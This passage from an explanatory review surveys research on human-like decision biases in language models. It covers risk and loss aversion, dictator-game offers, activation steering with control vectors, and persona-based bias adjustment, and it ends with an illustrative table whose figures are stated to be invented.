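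The cross-tuning experiment also used instruction data, not human ratings. In the earlier study, the certainty effect in GPT-3.5 rose from 0.24 to 0.67 in the version with human feedback, so ratings may matter more than instructions. But that comparison involves only one pair of models, and the developer may have changed other things between them.

### Following people's preferences at a cost

A model could also be biased because it treats people's choices as a guide to its own. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this with their two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In the version where people had a genuine preference, the model was told that the currencies were worth the same but that people would rather have, for example, 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 units of one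 currency.

When the sure amount was 10, following people's preference cost nothing, and the models followed it in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure amount in the preferred currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, following the preference halved the expected payoff, and the rate fell to 17.0%. These results combine GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, which did not differ significantly. Since the prompt reported the same preference each time, the drop shows that the payoff also influenced the choice. But 17.0% is still substantial when the only reason to give up half the expected payoff was that other people liked the currency.

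The influence did not always fall as the cost rose. In another experiment, the models read that participants had been either loss averse, giving losses more weight than equal gains, or the opposite. The models then accepted or rejected coin flips that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The report influenced GPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6, although rejecting the gamble costs 50 cents on average in the first case and nothing in the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly loss averse, so its choice was easiest to change on the $5 gamble. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference.

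Scientific papers had a similar effect. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains without a paper to read. The ratio rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, even though the paper treated loss aversion as a bias. With the full text, the ratio was 1.52. The prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following instructions.

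An experiment by Bini and colleagues makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. They gave 12 models a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with a prompt that only told the models to be rational investors, this prompt reduced rational answers by about 29 percentage points and increased human-like answers, the kind the models had been told to avoid, by about 20.

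Both experiments put the information in the prompt. They make it plausible that papers about biases could have the same effect when a model learns from them in pretraining, but testing this would require training one model with those papers and another without them.

### Newer and larger models

The summary was part of a larger project in which Bini and colleagues compared four families of models by generation and size:

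| Family | Newer, large | Newer, smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Each model answered 16 psychology questions 100 times. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or neither. The next table shows how the share of answers changed, in percentage points.

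| | Preferences, rational | Preferences, human-like | Beliefs, rational | Beliefs, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | -23 | +27 | +41 | -33 |
| Large instead of smaller | -33 | +22 | +24 | -16 |

The 22-point rise could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. So in newer models, answers about preferences became more human-like, while answers about beliefs became more rational.

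In one preference question, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In a second version, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final outcomes are the same in both versions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option.

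Another question tests whether a choice between an earlier and a later reward reverses when both are delayed, which the discounting experiments above did not test. GPT-4 was consistent in every run. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in every run, and Llama 3 70B did so in 93%. This is some evidence of present bias in older models, but it comes from a single textbook example that the models may have recognised.

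The researchers tested beliefs with forecasts as well as textbook questions. They showed six of the models charts of a randomly varying series and asked them to predict later values. The three smaller models, like people, expected the latest value to persist more than it did. The three large models got this about right when forecasting one step ahead, but overestimated persistence, as people do, when forecasting five steps ahead.

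Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback makes answers about preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help with questions about beliefs because those have correct answers. Their comparison can't test this because the amount of data, the network design and the tuning all changed from one generation to the next. Another possible explanation for the preference results is that the models recognized the published experiments, as discussed earlier.

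### Reasoning and expected value

The trend towards human-like preferences seems to conflict with results for recent reasoning models, which often choose whatever pays more on average. In the emotion experiments, Qwen3-4B did so almost every time when it reasoned and the prompt named no emotion. But Bini and colleagues tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. The answer format also put the choice before the explanation, so the models could not use the explanation to work out the choice.

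A model that writes out its steps can turn a question about preferences into arithmetic. The results would be consistent if larger models gave more human-like quick answers, but written reasoning replaced many of those answers with a calculation. Researchers could test this by asking a current model the six preference questions with reasoning turned on and off.

A model that maximises expected value could still give the human-like answer to the $1,000 and $2,000 question. Both options are worth $1,500 on average, so the wording can determine which one it picks. A better test of the conflict would make the sure option slightly worse in one version and slightly better in the other.

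Reasoning does not always make a model's choices more coherent. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated job search, the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 generally followed a consistent rule less often than the ordinary version. The reasoning versions had also received extra training, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

### Changing the story, the persona or the activations

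Cook and colleagues mainly studied the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to offer another. In their version the first player keeps everything if the second refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. They changed the role the model had in the game, with these approximate offers as a share of the money:

| | Advising the player | Playing, game described in the third person | Playing, game described as "you and I" |
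|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral and Llama advised the player to give almost nothing, but gave much more when they took the player's place. Taking on the role can therefore make a model give more than it would advise, which is another reason to use a control persona.

The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer a buyer a discount, but would receive the full price if the buyer refused. Offers generally fell towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly by keeping them from recalling research on the game. But it also changed the social situation, because people don't expect a currency trader to be generous to an institutional buyer. A new story about sharing,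 such as two strangers dividing mushrooms one of them found, would hide the game while keeping the reason to share.

Detailed personas had little effect in most models. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models tested this way. Gemma 3 made more selfish offers when the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. In the job search, which was meant to measure patience, personas had almost no effect even on Gemma 3.

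The job search may not measure patience accurately. Each day the simulated worker either accepts a wage for life or waits for another offer while receiving unemployment benefit, and a more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. From the wages the models accepted, the researchers estimated that money due a day later kept between 20% and 80% of its value on average. Even at 80%, $100 due in 30 days would be worth about 12 cents today. The models probably misjudged which wage was worth waiting for, which made them look impatient. The job search also made Mistral Small 3.1 look much more patient, and Phi 4 much less patient, than a mathematically equivalent story about selling an asset did.

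Finally, the researchers used control vectors, a form of steering. They compared the model's activations on two nearly identical prompts, one with an instruction to be "rationally optimizing" and the other with an instruction to be "fair and equitable". They then added the difference to the activations at varying strengths while the model played the dictator game. Steering one way moved offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made generous offers at extreme strengths. The prompts used to find the direction described the currency trade, so the direction affected sharing in more than one story.

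This is good evidence that the direction can change how much a model shares, but it doesn't show that the same direction produced the original offers, or whether the direction came from pretraining or tuning. The method was also unreliable in the job search. It changed Phi 4's estimated patience over a wide range but left Gemma 3's unchanged, and vectors designed for patience and for risk worked about equally well. Researchers have located parts of Qwen3-4B that influence its choices about time, but those results don't show how training produced those parts either.

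### Steering against a bias

*CogBias* makes the most direct attempt to remove biases by steering. It compared activations from prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with activations from prompts that warned against it, then subtracted the difference from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as they answered other questions. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

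A control experiment greatly weakens the case that the researchers had found the cause of the bias. Steering along random directions also reduced the bias, and the reduction from the chosen directions was only 1.6% greater. A direction found for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's computation, which could make it less sensitive to the biasing detail along with much else. Steering Qwen against biases in judgement lowered its scores on 25 general benchmarks by an average of 19.0 points, which supports this explanation. Llama lost less than one point, so general damage can't explain its result.

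A tester can easily misidentify what a direction represents. In an earlier stage of the project, a simple classifier could tell biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99% accuracy from the activations alone. But only the unbiased prompts began with a warning to think carefully, and the classifier was detecting that warning. Giving both prompts instructions of the same form removed this problem, though the difference between them could still represent advice to trust or distrust a shortcut.

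Stronger evidence would need to show that the chosen direction reduces the bias much more than random directions of the same size, that reversing it increases the bias, that the effect carries over to new tasks, and that the model remains as capable as before. Even then, the experiment would show how the model produces the bias, but not how it learned to.

### Correcting or setting a bias

A prompt can sometimes reduce a bias with less effort, but the results vary. In *CogBias*, prompts that warned against a bias made choices depend much less on the order of the options, but slightly worsened biases in judgement. In Bini and colleagues' study, telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice brought no detectable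 improvement.

Other researchers want to give a model a particular amount of bias, so that a simulated person behaves more like a real one. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) uses personas based on 1,000 Americans for this purpose. Each persona described one person's measured tendencies, such as altruism, patience and aversion to inequality. Three models then played the ultimatum game, in which both players receive nothing if the second player rejects the first player's offer.

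Without personas, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 of the 100 coins. With personas, they refused unfair offers more often, and a persona with all 21 tendencies reduced the gap between GPT-4o's acceptances and people's by 69%. The match in offers improved less, by 14% to 33% across the three models with the better of two sets of tendencies. The tendencies came from different people than those who had played the game, so the match is only between populations. A persona that states how strongly someone punishes unfairness also comes close to telling the model when to refuse, so its success reveals little about why the model accepted low offers without it.

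*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) presents a system that sets a model's bias to a chosen strength. They built it after a trial in which persona descriptions in ordinary language failed to produce the expected biases. Four models answered a framing problem as a pharmacist, as an economist or with no persona, and the researchers expected the economist to be less susceptible to framing. Only GPT-4o Mini showed this pattern, and in DeepSeek-V3 the economist was more susceptible than the pharmacist.

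With CoBRA, a researcher specifies how strong a bias should be, such as 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The system measures the model's current bias using classic experiments, then adjusts the prompt, activations or parameters and measures again until the bias reaches the target. CoBRA covers four biases, including framing and the bandwagon effect, a form of conformity. In a demonstration, simulated people with a stronger bandwagon effect picked up more of the mood of the posts they read.

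The system can set the strength of a bias without identifying its cause, just as a thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without detecting why the room was cold. Liu, Shang and Jin likewise say that matching a human pattern of behaviour doesn't imply a human-like bias inside the model. Setting a bias is still useful to a tester, who could create versions of a model with weak, medium and strong conformity and check whether a new conformity test ranks them correctly.

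### Tracing the effect of a poor childhood

These experiments test where a bias comes from in general, but not why a life-experience trait changes it. A tester could adapt the comparison of base and tuned models to study this, using an open base model and two versions tuned on different data. Each model continues an interview with the 42-year-old woman in Dublin, and the tester compares the probabilities of "€50 today" and "€60 in a month". Scoring all the models this way avoids the mismatch in the early tuning study. The percentages are invented.

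| Takes the €50 | Green front door | Poor childhood | "You are impatient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 54% | 68% |
| Tuned on dataset X | 18% | 40% | 97% |
| Tuned on dataset Y | 30% | 51% | 98% |

The poor childhood adds 10 points in the base model, so part of the effect was there before tuning. It adds 22 and 21 points in the tuned versions. The effect of openly calling the woman impatient also grew, from 24 points to 79 and 68, so tuning may have made the model follow every description more closely, rather than both datasets teaching it a stereotype about poverty. If the effect of poverty had doubled while that of the impatience sentence stayed the same, the tester would have better reason to search the tuning data for stereotypes about people who grew up poor.
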